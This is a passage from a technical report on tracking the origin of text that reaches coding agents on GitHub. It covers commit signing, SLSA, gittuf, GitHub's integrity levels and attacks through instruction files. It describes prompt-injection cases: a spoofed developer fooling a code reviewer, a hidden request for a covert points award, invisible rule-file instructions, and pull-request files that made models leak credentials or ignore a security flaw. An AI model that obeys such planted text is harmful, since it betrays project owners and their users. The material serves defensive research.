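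An explicit list of trusted accounts avoids both mistakes, though somebody has to keep it up to date. It also has to match names exactly, as the "glthub-actions" account in the Cline incident shows.

### Names and signatures on commits

Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, keeps a separate record for repository files in each commit. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, distinguish the author, who makes a change, the committer, who saves it as a commit, and the pusher, who uploads it. Only the pusher has to log in to the server. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the user's computer, where the user can type anything. GitHub then links the commit to whichever account has registered that address, so a forged commit can appear with a well-known developer's name and a link to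 the developer's profile.

SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* describes a demonstration in which the company Manifold Security put a trusted developer's name and email address on malicious changes, and a reviewer built on Claude approved them. The reviewer's workflow automatically approved requests from "recognized industry legends". This rule gave no protection because anyone can enter another developer's name and email address. It would have been a poor rule even with a reliable identity check, since a developer's good reputation doesn't prove that the code is safe.

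Developers can protect a commit by signing it. Git computes a hash that covers the changes, the message, the author and committer fields and the state of the files, and the developer signs the hash with a private key. Anybody with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. Each commit also contains the hashes of the commits before it, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. However, Git has no mechanism for deciding which keys to trust (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*), so a valid signature from an unknown key establishes very little.

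Holtgrave and colleagues examined about 50,000 of the most widely used open-source projects and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit. In 72.1% of projects nobody had ever signed one, and only 0.2% of projects had signatures on every commit. About half of the commits made in 2023 were signed, so a small minority of users must account for all of those signatures. A harness that rejected unsigned commits would exclude nearly all contributors.

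### SLSA, in-toto and gittuf

Other systems record how a change got into a project, which a signature on a commit doesn't show. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a set of graded security requirements, and its version 1.2 added a track for source code. The track has four levels:

1. The project uses version control.
2. The host keeps a continuous history of a branch and issues a tamper-resistant statement for each new revision, with who made the change, when, and which controls applied.
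3. The host enforces the organization's own rules on chosen branches.
4. Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

SLSA's *Source* defines source provenance much like the minimal record above: how, where and when a revision came to exist, through what process, who contributed and which revisions it follows. But a provenance statement reflects only what the host observed, and covers only revisions made after a branch joined the scheme. The host may have nothing to attest about a revision on an unprotected branch. Review agents spend much of their time on such revisions, since an outsider's pull request usually comes from a branch the project doesn't protect.

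SLSA also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from the second review when it merges changes, provided nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent could meet that condition and still write what a stranger requested in an issue, because the condition doesn't cover influence over the agent's input.

In-toto deals with a later stage. Holtgrave and colleagues describe it as a chain of signatures that runs from the commit through building and packaging to the package manager. Each signed statement, or *attestation*, describes one step. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) notes that an attestation can name a package's source commit but doesn't record whether that commit was ever the legitimate latest state of its branch.

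Gittuf, an open-source project, keeps a signed log inside the repository. Developers add an entry signed with their own key every time they push a change, and the log also records code review approvals and changes to the project's security rules. New entries can only go at the end, so other users can detect missing or reordered ones. Yelgundhalli and colleagues designed it this way because the host otherwise keeps the only log, which users can't check. An attacker who takes over one privileged account on an ordinary host can switch off a rule, make a forbidden change and switch the rule back on.

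With gittuf, each developer can independently check a change against the rules. In tests on repositories as busy as those of Git and Kubernetes, checking a push took less than 0.59 seconds and gittuf's data increased storage by less than 4%. The difficulty is getting people to use it. Projects at two open-source foundations had adopted gittuf by 2025, and Bloomberg was running a pilot. In 2024 OpenSSF announced plans to connect gittuf with in-toto so that gittuf could supply SLSA's source attestations. But when a maintainer clicks "merge" on GitHub's website, GitHub doesn't create a gittuf entry. The closest substitute is the gittuf project's own GitHub app, which records approvals of pull requests.

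| Record | What it establishes | Text it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Author association | The account's relation to the project, according to GitHub | Repository files; the original author of pasted words |
| Git's author field | The name and address that somebody typed | Issues and comments |
| Signed commit | The holder of a key signed this content | Unsigned commits; issues and comments |
| SLSA source provenance | How a revision reached a protected branch, according to the host | Unprotected branches; issues and comments |
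| In-toto attestation | Which commit and steps produced a package | Issues and comments |
| Gittuf log | Who pushed each change and who approved it | Issues and comments |

Text that any stranger can write therefore has the least protected record of its origin. A harness has only GitHub's record of who posted an issue or comment, and cannot check it independently. A project could store its issues in Git, as the tool Git-bug does, and sign them there, but people who report a single bug would probably not bother with signing keys.

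This is less of a problem for now because GitHub correctly reported nearly all the outside attackers in the census as having no association with the project, and none of those attackers needed to forge GitHub's records. A harness that kept the association and acted on it would have had the information it needed without signatures.

### Template text under a stranger's name

Even an accurate record of who opened an issue or pull request can give the wrong author for part of its text, because that part may come from the project's template. For example, OpenHands's pull-request template contains a hidden line asking agents to leave one section for the human contributor. The line appears in each new pull request that uses the template, under the name of the person who opened it.

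Nakibly and Babo needed to remove such text before they could say who was addressing agents. For every repository with a suspicious item, they fetched every version of its templates since August 2025, both from the repository and from the owner's shared template folder. They compared each hidden passage with every HTML comment in those files, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and spacing. A passage counted as template text if it met any one of these conditions:

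- The two texts were equal.
- One contained the other, and the shorter was at least half as long as the longer.
- Their *Jaccard similarity* was at least 0.85. This is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

If a template comment has 20 different words and a contributor replaces one with a new word, the two versions share 19 of their 21 distinct words. That is a similarity of about 0.90, so the passage matches. If the contributor replaces two words, the versions share 18 of 22, or about 0.82, which is too low to match.

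The census's language models had confirmed 13,141 items as containing hidden text aimed at an AI agent, but the check showed that in 7,890 of them, or 60%, all of the hidden text came from templates. Without the check, the census would have attributed the projects' own words to thousands of people who had only filled in a form. The researchers decided against simply discarding repeated text, because attackers also repeat text in their campaigns.

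Reviewers later found 50 items that still contained the project's template text, posted by outside contributors. Of these, 18 also contained other hidden text, so the item as a whole didn't qualify for removal. In the other 32, the program had found no matching template, usually because the project kept the template somewhere unusual or no stored version was close enough.

A defender shouldn't copy these conditions unchanged. They suit a census, where a few errors hardly affect the totals, but an attacker could exploit the second condition. If someone inserted a 290-character instruction into a 300-character template comment, the template would still make up just over half of the result, so the whole comment would count as the project's own. The similarity condition has a comparable weakness, since deleting "not" from a long passage barely changes the score. A harness would do better to exempt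 only the exact words of the template and treat everything else in the post as the poster's. It should also take the template from the default branch, where outsiders can't edit it.

### Hidden notes between a project's own agents

Many projects use hidden comments to steer their own agents. The census contains 1,519 such comments from 178 projects, which make up two thirds of the items that addressed an agent. In 71% of the 1,519, agents coordinate with each other. For example, before taking on an issue, a worker agent in a project called aidevops posts a hidden claim containing a random number, its name and the time. It waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the earliest claim wins. In most of the rest, a maintainer or a template gives the project's agent an instruction, such as a word to include in its report.

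The practice is spreading quickly. Between June and September 2026, its rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects involved rose from 11 to 69. The true volume is much larger than the census count, because nearly half of these notes were in comments, and Nakibly and Babo had only a small sample of comments.

Such a note, or *marker*, is ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can forge one. The random number in an aidevops claim doesn't prevent this, because an impostor can make one up. If the program that reads the claims doesn't check who posted them, a stranger could reserve every issue and leave the real agents idle. Forty-seven markers in ten projects would be more useful to an attacker than claims, because they record that something has been approved, is ready to merge or may skip a check.

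Nakibly and Babo didn't see anyone forge a marker that a project uses. Only one repository in their data, Microsoft's agent-framework, had both attacks and markers of its own. One attacker there posted a fake note to the triage agent, but in an invented format that didn't resemble the project's. The researchers didn't examine whether the programs that read markers check the author, so nobody knows how many of the 178 projects a forger could fool. The lack of forgeries may only mean that attackers haven't noticed the opportunity yet.

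Checking who wrote a marker takes little work, because GitHub supplies the author of every comment along with its text. Nakibly and Babo recommend that an agent or script accept a marker only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label on the issue. They also advise against removing every hidden comment, as one platform does before its agent reads a thread, because this removes real markers along with forged ones. To remove only the comments that outsiders hide, the harness needs each commenter's account and role.

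### Text that one person posts for another

Checking the author fails when an insider passes on an outsider's words. In the invented example, a maintainer who was trying to help pasted a chat user's paragraph into a comment, which GitHub correctly labels as a member's. An agent whose harness accepts members' comments would receive that paragraph, along with anything hidden in it that the maintainer didn't notice.

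The census contains a similar real attack in which the go-between was a program. The owner of Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord, has a coding agent build features that players request. The bot files each request as an issue in the repository. One player requested a new command and added hidden text saying that using it should secretly award the player a million points. The player also asked the agent to keep this quiet during review. The account that filed the issue was authorized to do so, and only a record of the text's origin could have shown that a player wrote it.

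A relaying program can fill in that field automatically. The Discord bot receives each request from a particular user, so it could attach that user's identity in a form the user can't edit. Text pasted by people is harder to trace, because GitHub can't distinguish typed words from copied ones. A project can ask its maintainers to put outside text in quotation blocks or link to the original, but this works only if they remember to do it. A harness could also search for the same wording in earlier posts by strangers, which would catch text copied from another issue but not from a private chat.

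### Whether a proven origin should loosen restrictions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, suggests that provenance could justify giving an agent more freedom, as well as withholding text from it. Strict rules against acting on outside text stop an agent from doing useful things, such as following the documentation of a service it has to call. The paper proposes that the harness might apply milder restrictions if the documentation has a valid signature or if a code change comes from an authenticated maintainer. Under this proposal, authentication must never confer trust automatically, an explicit policy has to authorise each relaxation, and the harness must keep checking what the agent does.

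The paper compares agents with web browsers. A browser usually loads a script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, so it can identify which site supplied the code, and it can restrict what the code may do. An agent often can't identify the source of an instruction and has no equally dependable way to limit the instruction's effects. Better provenance would let the agent identify the source but wouldn't limit those effects, so the proposal keeps the checks on the agent's actions.

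The census gives some support to the idea that a project's own agents can treat an author's role in the project as a reason to trust a text, since nearly all the attacks by non-owners came from accounts with no role. Visiting agents need some other reason, because the owner may be the attacker. Eleven of the 13 attacks posted by repository owners were the bait issues, which targeted any agent that came to work on them, and the "owner" label on those issues was correct.

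Stolen accounts are the other difficulty. The attacker in the November campaign held thousands of them, and GitHub would still report each account's usual role. If agents began to obey maintainers more readily than strangers, maintainers' accounts would also become more valuable to steal. Relaxing only a few restrictions for maintainers would limit the damage. For instance, a harness might let an agent skip confirmation when editing files that an authenticated maintainer's comment mentions, but still block access to secrets and the network.

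## Trust labels: deciding which texts reach the agent

Even with a record of who wrote each text, a harness needs a rule for deciding which texts reach the agent. A text's *trust label* marks how far the agent may trust it. A program can work out the label from the text's origin and from what trusted people have done with the text since. A *trust floor* is the lowest label a text may have and still reach the agent. For example, if a project sets its floor at "written by a member", the agent never receives a stranger's bug report.

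A trusted person can raise the label of a particular text, for instance by reading a stranger's issue and marking it as safe. This *endorsement* doesn't affect the author's other posts.

A trust label is a claim about a text's origin and endorsement, while a screening verdict is about its content, so the two can disagree. The README that told language models to buy a digital token would get a high-trust label but fail a good screening, while a stranger's harmless bug report would get a low-trust label and pass. Sometimes a text can't be judged by its content alone, because, as Nakibly and Babo point out, the same words can be harmless or malicious depending on who wrote them and whose agent they address. For example, a project can configure its own triage agent by telling it to skip something, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

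*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that maintainers who filter by content must keep choosing between missed attacks and false alarms, because attackers learn to split an attack across several fields or surround it with innocent text. To get a higher trust label, an attacker has to take over a trusted account or get a trusted person to endorse the text.

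### GitHub's integrity levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub's automated workflows. A developer describes a task in a Markdown file, and the system turns the file into an ordinary workflow. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview on June 11. Its trust labels are called *integrity levels*, and *integrity filtering* is the removal of texts below the floor. GitHub's manual defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

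| Level | Texts that get it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests; commits in the history of the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Texts by owners, members, collaborators, recognised bots and users on a trusted list; pull requests from the project's own branches; everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Texts by contributors and by newcomers whom GitHub classes as first-time contributors |
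| `none` | Texts by people with no association with the project, or with no earlier commits on GitHub |
| `blocked` | Texts by users on the project's blocked list |

Pull requests from the project's own branches count as `approved` because only people with write access can create those branches. A project can set any level except `blocked` as its floor, and the agent then receives texts at that level or higher. Public repositories have a floor of `approved` by default. Private and internal repositories have no floor by default.

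The agent reaches GitHub's tools through a program called a *gateway*. When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway works out each issue's level and removes issues below the floor before the list reaches the model. It logs each removal with the author's name and association, the tool that returned the text and the reason. GitHub Next suggests that maintainers start with the floor at `approved`, then adjust it after reviewing the log.

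The gateway can filter only text that passes through it. If a workflow copies an issue's description straight into the prompt, as Flutter's template does, a filter on the agent's tools cannot remove it. Nor can the filter remove files that the workflow has already downloaded.

GitHub arrived at five levels in stages, starting with two. GitHub (2025) introduced "lockdown mode" in December for its MCP server, a program that gives agents access to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In public repositories, lockdown mode withheld text written by anyone without push access (permission to upload changes). The same release also began screening text from all authors by default, removing invisible characters and other hidden text.

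GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for March 18 reports that the default floors replaced automatic lockdown. The *Weekly Update* five days later describes a fix for workflows that logged in as a GitHub App, a kind of account for programs. These workflows had been exempt from the floor in public repositories, so strangers' text could reach the agent.

The change also altered who counts as trusted. Lockdown mode checked for push access, whereas `approved` depends on author association. An organization member's comments therefore count as `approved` even in a repository where the member has only read access. A member who keeps their membership private appears as a contributor, so their comments count as `unapproved` unless the project puts them on its trusted list.

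### Blocks, refusals and endorsements

Projects can make exceptions for particular people and texts. According to the manual, the gateway first finds the text's base level from the table above, then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is `blocked`.
2. If the text carries a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", the level is `none`.
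3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is max(base, `approved`).
4. If the text carries an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", the level is max(base, `approved`).
5. Otherwise, the base level stands.

The refusal and approval labels are ordinary GitHub labels, the tags that maintainers put on issues and pull requests. The expression max(base, `approved`) means the higher of the two levels, so an endorsement raises a stranger's issue to `approved` but leaves a merged pull request at `merged`.

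Maintainers can also endorse a text with an emoji reaction if the project turns this feature on. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart raises a text to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to `none`. Only reactions from accounts at `approved` or above count. Reactions are useful for comments, which can't carry GitHub labels of their own.

GitHub's documents list different steps. GitHub Next's list starts with the base level and then applies trusted users, approval labels, approving reactions, disapproving reactions and blocks, with later steps overriding earlier ones. It leaves out refusal labels. The manual's ordered list includes refusal labels but leaves out reactions, as does GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, which states the rules as formal requirements.

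The lists agree where they overlap. A block overrides everything, and an endorsement never lowers a level. But none of them explicitly covers an issue that has both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up. In the specification, a refusal overrides "any promotion", which suggests that the issue would stay at `none`. A project that uses both features should test this case.

### Five texts and one floor

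Suppose that a public project keeps the default floor of `approved` and uses "human-reviewed" as its approval label. An agent asks for five texts, all invented:

| Text | Base level | Final level | Reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report by Priya, who has no association with the project | `none` | `none` | No |
| Comment by Omar, who corrected a typo in 2019 | `unapproved` | `unapproved` | No |
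| Comment by "lena-k", a member | `approved` | `approved` | Yes |
| Feature request by Jun, who has no association with the project, with the label "human-reviewed" | `none` | `approved` | Yes |
| Pull request by Tomas, an outsider, which a maintainer has merged | `merged` | `merged` | Yes |

Priya and Jun have the same standing in the project, and their texts are treated differently only because a maintainer endorsed Jun's. If another maintainer added "needs-security-review" to Jun's request, it would fall back to `none` and the agent would no longer receive it.

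The gateway gives the whole comment by "lena-k" the member's level, including the paragraph pasted from a chat user.

### A lower floor for triage

A floor of `approved` is too high for an agent that labels incoming bug reports, because it would withhold most of them. Lowering the floor to `unapproved` lets in Omar's comment but still keeps out Priya's report, the text that most needs triage.

GitHub's advice is inconsistent about whose content a triage workflow should see. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with agents, recommends a triage workflow named Repo Assist because it sees all incoming content, including content from untrusted users. But the guide sets the workflow's floor at `unapproved`, which excludes people unassociated with the repository. GitHub Next recommends the same floor for triage because it excludes newcomers with no history. The manual suggests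 `none` for spam detection and for workflows that analyse public data, provided someone reviews the results before anything acts on them.

A triage agent that must read strangers' reports therefore needs a floor of `none`. All five texts would then reach it, as would any text with a refusal label, because a refusal lowers a text only to `none`. The specification includes a test for this behaviour. At this floor, only the blocked list keeps a text from the agent.

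The floor no longer protects such an agent, so the project has to limit what the agent can do, for instance to adding labels. The project can keep the floor at `approved` for a separate agent that writes code. In the example, the triage agent would label Priya's report as a bug, a maintainer would read it and add "human-reviewed", and the coding agent could then work on it. This adds little work if a maintainer already decides which bugs are worth fixing.

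Besides triage, an older GitHub page on lockdown mode lists spam detection, public dashboards and workflows that respond to commands in comments as jobs that require reading strangers' text. A command workflow can read everyone's comments but check the commenter's permissions before acting, so it needs the commenter's identity even without a floor.

### The theory behind the filter

Integrity filtering is based on *decentralized information flow control*, a method of tracking where data comes from and restricting where it may go. Every piece of data and every agent carries two labels, each of which is a set of tags. The *secrecy label* records which confidential sources the data came from, and the *integrity label* records how trustworthy it is. GitHub Next gives the rules as set comparisons, where A ⊆ B means that every tag in A is also in B:

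| Action | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a text | Text's tags ⊆ agent's tags | Agent's tags ⊆ text's tags |
| Agent writes to a destination | Agent's tags ⊆ destination's tags | Destination's tags ⊆ agent's tags |

An agent may therefore read only secrets it has clearance for, and may write them only to places with at least the same clearance. For integrity, the comparisons are reversed. An agent may read only texts that meet its minimum trust level, and may write only to places whose minimum trust level it meets.

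The integrity levels fit these rules if each level includes the tags of the levels below it. Let U, A and M stand for `unapproved`, `approved` and `merged`:

- `none` = {}
- `unapproved` = {U}
- `approved` = {U, A}
- `merged` = {U, A, M}

An agent with a floor of `approved` has the integrity label {U, A}. Omar's comment has only {U}, so the agent can't read it. Tomas's pull request has {U, A, M}, which includes both required tags, so the agent can read it. Under the write rule, the agent couldn't write directly to a branch that requires {U, A, M}. It could only propose a change and leave the merge to someone with more authority.

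Kenneth Biba set out a similar model in 1977, in which users and data have ordered levels of integrity. The rule is "read up, write down", so that low-quality data can't corrupt anything above it. Sets of tags are more flexible than a single order of levels because a tag can name a particular project. A text tagged as approved for a compiler project needn't count as approved for a web app, since neither project's set of tags contains the other's.

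GitHub divides the work between two programs. A *guard* labels the data from a particular source. The guard for GitHub data, for example, gives a collaborator's review comment the level `approved`. The *reference monitor* compares these labels with the agent's and decides what to let through. According to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, guards only label data and never make access decisions.

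The monitor treats tags as arbitrary strings, so it works the same way for any source. To cover Jira, another company's issue tracker, GitHub would have to write a new guard but could leave the monitor unchanged. But the monitor can't catch a guard's mistakes, so if a guard labels a stranger's text as `approved`, the monitor lets it through.

According to the monitor's documentation on pkg.go.dev, it can respond to a forbidden read in three ways. In "strict" mode it refuses the request, and in "filter" mode it removes the forbidden items from a list and returns the rest. In "propagate" mode it allows the read but changes the agent's labels:

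new secrecy = agent's secrecy ∪ text's secrecy

new integrity = agent's integrity ∩ text's integrity

If an agent with the integrity label {U, A} reads Omar's comment in this mode, its label shrinks to {U}, and it can no longer write anywhere that requires A. The agent could then read a stranger's report, but it would lose some of its permissions, whereas filtering withholds the report and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. In all three modes, the monitor blocks writes that break the rules.

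The secrecy half of the system is less complete. GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows tracks the movement of private data but doesn't yet prevent leaks. The gateway's README, GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), describes a secrecy check on writing. However, for workflows that may read all repositories, which is the default scope, the README sets this check to a wildcard that accepts every secrecy tag. The gap matters because, as Levi reports in *GitLost*, an attacker could use a public issue to extract data from an organization's private repositories.

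GitHub Next compares its approach with FIDES, a research system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES labels messages and tool results, and checks the labels against a fixed policy before the agent takes any consequential action. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark mainly of office tasks such as handling email and making payments. Without the policy checks, attacks worked against every design in the comparison, including FIDES, so labels alone didn't stop them. With its policies on, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These results are good evidence for the general method, but AgentDojo doesn't test whether author association is a good basis for labels.

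### Merged text from any author

An outsider's merged pull request has the `merged` level, which ranks above a comment by the project's owner. GitHub Next reasons that a maintainer has accepted the change and that nobody can alter a commit afterwards. A commit from a fork can appear under the original project's address, as described earlier, but it doesn't qualify as `merged` because it isn't in the history of the default branch.

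But a maintainer who merges a patch is mainly endorsing what the code does, and may not have considered how an agent would interpret a sentence in the documentation. The token-buying README was on its project's default branch, so it would count as `merged` and pass even the highest floor. The same would be true of the poisoned files that Zhu and colleagues tested, if an attacker got them merged.

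The level also applies to the merged pull request's description, where an outsider could hide an instruction before the merge or add one afterwards. Reverting a bad commit doesn't lower its level, because Git undoes the change in a new commit and leaves the old one in the branch's history.

A floor of `merged` can also stop an agent from doing its job. A pull request awaiting review is unmerged, so a review agent with this floor couldn't fetch it through GitHub's tools, yet GitHub Next recommends the setting for code review. It suits an agent that reorganises existing code. A review agent's floor can be no higher than `approved`, and even then a maintainer has to endorse outsiders' pull requests before the agent can read them.

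### Private repositories

Everything in a private repository counts as `approved`, whoever wrote it. This is reasonable when only employees who trust each other have access. It is riskier when contractors have access, or when a program files customers' emails as issues, which gives a customer's words the same trust level as the owner's.

Raising the floor from `none` to `approved` doesn't help much here. Every text starts at `approved`, so the change removes only texts that somebody has refused or disapproved. To separate customers' emails from employees' issues, the project would have to block the account that files the emails or have the program that files them add a refusal label.

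The lack of a default floor could also expose private projects to text from public ones. A workflow's default scope is every repository its access token can reach. If an agent in a private repository looks up a related issue in the organization's public project, it would apparently receive unfiltered text from strangers unless the workflow sets its own floor. The workflow should therefore set one, even if everyone in the private repository is trustworthy.

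### Careless and automatic endorsements

Members may endorse text without considering whether it is safe for agents. People on GitHub use a thumbs-up to show that they want a feature or agree with a comment. If a project turns on reactions with the default settings, the gateway also treats every thumbs-up from a member as confirmation that the text is safe for agents. A project could avoid most accidental endorsements by choosing a less common reaction, such as the rocket, which the manual allows.

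Approval labels are more deliberate, but GitHub's published rules check only whether a text has the label. A project can set a minimum level for the person reacting to a text. The manual lists no such setting for labels, so the project must control who and what can add them. For example, GitHub's issue templates can add labels automatically, so if a template included an approval label, every issue opened with it would count as endorsed.

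A triage agent that adds labels could cause the same problem. One of GitHub Next's examples uses "triaged" as an approval label. If the triage agent can add that label, a stranger could write an issue that tricks the agent into adding it. The issue would then rise to `approved` and pass the floor of a second agent that writes code. A project can prevent this by letting only people add approval labels.

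*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, calls a chain of this kind an endorsement cascade. It adds an extra tag, E, to any endorsed value, and no later step can remove it. A policy can then treat endorsed data differently from data that was trustworthy from the start. GitHub's levels don't make this distinction, since a member's own issue and a stranger's endorsed issue are both `approved`.

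The paper also mentions *transparent endorsement*, a rule that stops attackers from endorsing data they can't read. A similar rule would be useful for maintainers, because someone who adds "human-reviewed" after reading the rendered page also endorses any hidden text in the issue. The maintainer should see the raw text first, or the harness should remove hidden text from outsiders' issues before passing them to the agent.

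### A stolen maintainer's account

GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because the attacker's comments will still be labeled `approved`. The attacker can also endorse other people's texts. If the account has write access, the attacker can merge changes too, which creates text at the highest level.

Once the project discovers the theft, it can add the account to the blocked list. An organization can also keep a shared list in a GitHub variable, a stored setting that workflows read when they run, so that its security team can block an account in every workflow without editing each one. Blocking the account also hides the maintainer's genuine posts from agents, and any malicious files that the attacker merged remain in people's copies of the project.

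The block itself also has a gap. Some workflows run ordinary scripts before the agent starts, for example to save recent comments to a file. A separate filter covers what those scripts fetch with GitHub's command-line program. It applies the floor but not the lists of blocked users, trusted users, approval labels and refusal labels, which the system works out only later. A script could therefore save a stolen maintainer account's comments to a file, where the agent could read them even though the account is on the blocked list.

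### Useful reports that never reach the agent

A trust floor mostly withholds harmless text, because attacks are rare even in Gemini CLI's tracker. With the default floor, an agent would miss a great many genuine bug reports for each attack it avoided.

This has happened in GitHub's own project. In April 2026, GitHub's *Weekly Update* described a triage agent that was supposed to label an issue but couldn't read even the title, because the filter had removed it. The agent skipped the labelling and opened a discussion asking the maintainers to look at the issue.

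People can still read a filtered issue on GitHub, so filtering usually just delays the response. The delay is more serious if maintainers depend on the agent to tell them what is urgent, because a first-time user who reports a dangerous security hole would then wait longer than a member who reports a menu typo. To avoid this, the project could give its triage agent a floor of `none` and very few permissions, or have a simple script notify a maintainer of every issue the filter removes.

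Lowering the floor to `unapproved` is a weaker compromise. It still excludes many first-time reporters, and an attacker can qualify by getting a single typo fix merged. This floor would have kept out nearly all the outside attackers in the census, but those attackers had no reason to seek a higher trust level if their targets weren't filtering by author.

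## Instruction files: which texts may give the agent orders

A trust floor controls which texts reach the agent, but it doesn't determine which of them the agent should obey. A text can be trustworthy as information without having *authority*, the right to give the agent orders. For example, the official manual for a payment service may be entirely reliable about how to call the service and still have no authority to order a coding agent to delete a project's tests.

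Authority can also be limited by subject. An agent may follow a project's style guide on how to name variables, but not on where to send the project's passwords. GitHub's integrity levels don't make this distinction, so a member's passing opinion and a member's order are both `approved`.

In practice, harnesses grant authority mainly by file name and location, whoever wrote the file.

### How a harness finds its orders

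According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads files named CLAUDE.md from the folder where the session starts and every folder above it, and adds those in subfolders when the agent reads files there. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps away. If it imports the project's README, anyone who can change the README can change the agent's orders.

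Codex looks for AGENTS.md instead. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a search from the project's top folder down to the current one. Codex joins the files it finds, and later files override earlier ones. It stops adding files once they total 32 KiB. Neither search checks who wrote a file.

Instruction files also last longer in a session than most text. After Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back in the prompt.

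An outsider can exploit this without getting anything merged:

1. The outsider adds an instruction file to a fork and opens a pull request.
2. The project's review workflow downloads the proposed version of the project, including the new file.
3. The harness starts in that folder and loads the file as the project's orders.
4. The agent reviews the pull request under orders from the person who sent it.

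The model can't detect the switch, because the outsider's file arrives where the owner's would, with the same introduction from the harness. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that although the model can refuse an instruction, it is the harness that loads the file as authoritative. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as an ordinary user message, so the file doesn't have the highest formal priority. But Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for GitHub workflows, instructed the model to "always read and follow" it.

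### Poisoned rule files in 2025

The first attacks on instruction files relied on developers adopting a malicious file. Cursor, an AI code editor, calls its instruction files rules, and developers share collections of them online. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes how the company Pillar Security hid instructions in a rule file using invisible Unicode characters. When a user asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent added a script from an attacker's site and didn't mention it. The characters were also invisible on GitHub's page for approving pull requests.

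Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. GitHub also said users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but on May 1 it began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 314 malicious instructions into rule files from a popular public collection, then asked Cursor and Copilot to tidy up code. When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate was between 66.9% and 84.1% in five projects. On one of those projects, the rate was lower for Copilot, at 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

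These rates describe editors from mid-2025 that could run any command without asking. Liu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the editor ran only part of the planted command, although a manual check found that the whole command ran in 89.6% of the successes. The wording of the planted text mattered much more than the user's request. When they varied the request, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks worked, but when they tried two less persuasive versions of the planted text, one never worked and the other worked once.

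Cursor versions up to 1.7 loaded a project's rule files automatically. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) notes that with permissive settings, this could let an attacker run commands remotely.

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

In the 2025 attacks, a developer or project had already accepted the poisoned file. Isbarov and colleagues tested files that nobody had accepted, in workflows that review outside contributions without waiting for a maintainer's permission. Such workflows could be common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mention Google's, though it didn't show how many run automatically for outsiders.

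For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack as a pull request, issue or comment, and lets GitHub run the agent. It then checks the result and deletes the repository. To determine whether the agent leaked a secret, for example, a program inspects what appeared on GitHub. When an attack was meant to make a review overlook a flaw, another model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

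The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on workflows built on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's agents and on Cline. Some scenarios applied to several workflows, which made 23 combinations, and 15 of these succeeded with at least one model. They ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs with a given model either all succeeded or all failed. Every provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one attack that they rated high severity.

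Testing on live workflows revealed attacks that simulations missed. Isbarov and colleagues also ran three simulated benchmarks on 69 matched cases, 14 of which had succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES, detected four of the 14, and the other two benchmarks detected none. The simulators lacked details such as the access token that GitHub's download step leaves on disk. Live testing also ruled out a false alarm. One attack that moved a release tag worked five times from the owner's account, but GitHub never started the workflow when an outsider tried the attack from a fork.

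### The same instruction by two routes

Isbarov and colleagues' main finding is that workflows loaded instruction files from unmerged pull requests and treated them as the project's own orders. They tried two attacks using such files on each of the three large providers' workflows.

One attack directed the agent to reveal a credential in its review. The other affected only the agent's judgement, using a pull request that added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. The pull request also added an instruction file telling the reviewer not to comment on such comparisons because another team handled them. Claude obeyed and raised only unrelated points, but it reported the flaw when the instruction file was absent. This second attack works even if the agent has no access to a command line or secrets, so limiting the agent's permissions would do little to stop it.

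To separate the effect of the file from the effect of its wording, the researchers also put the same instructions in the pull request's description. The table shows which route worked for each model:

| Models | Reveal a credential | Overlook the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | File only | File only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | File only | File and description |
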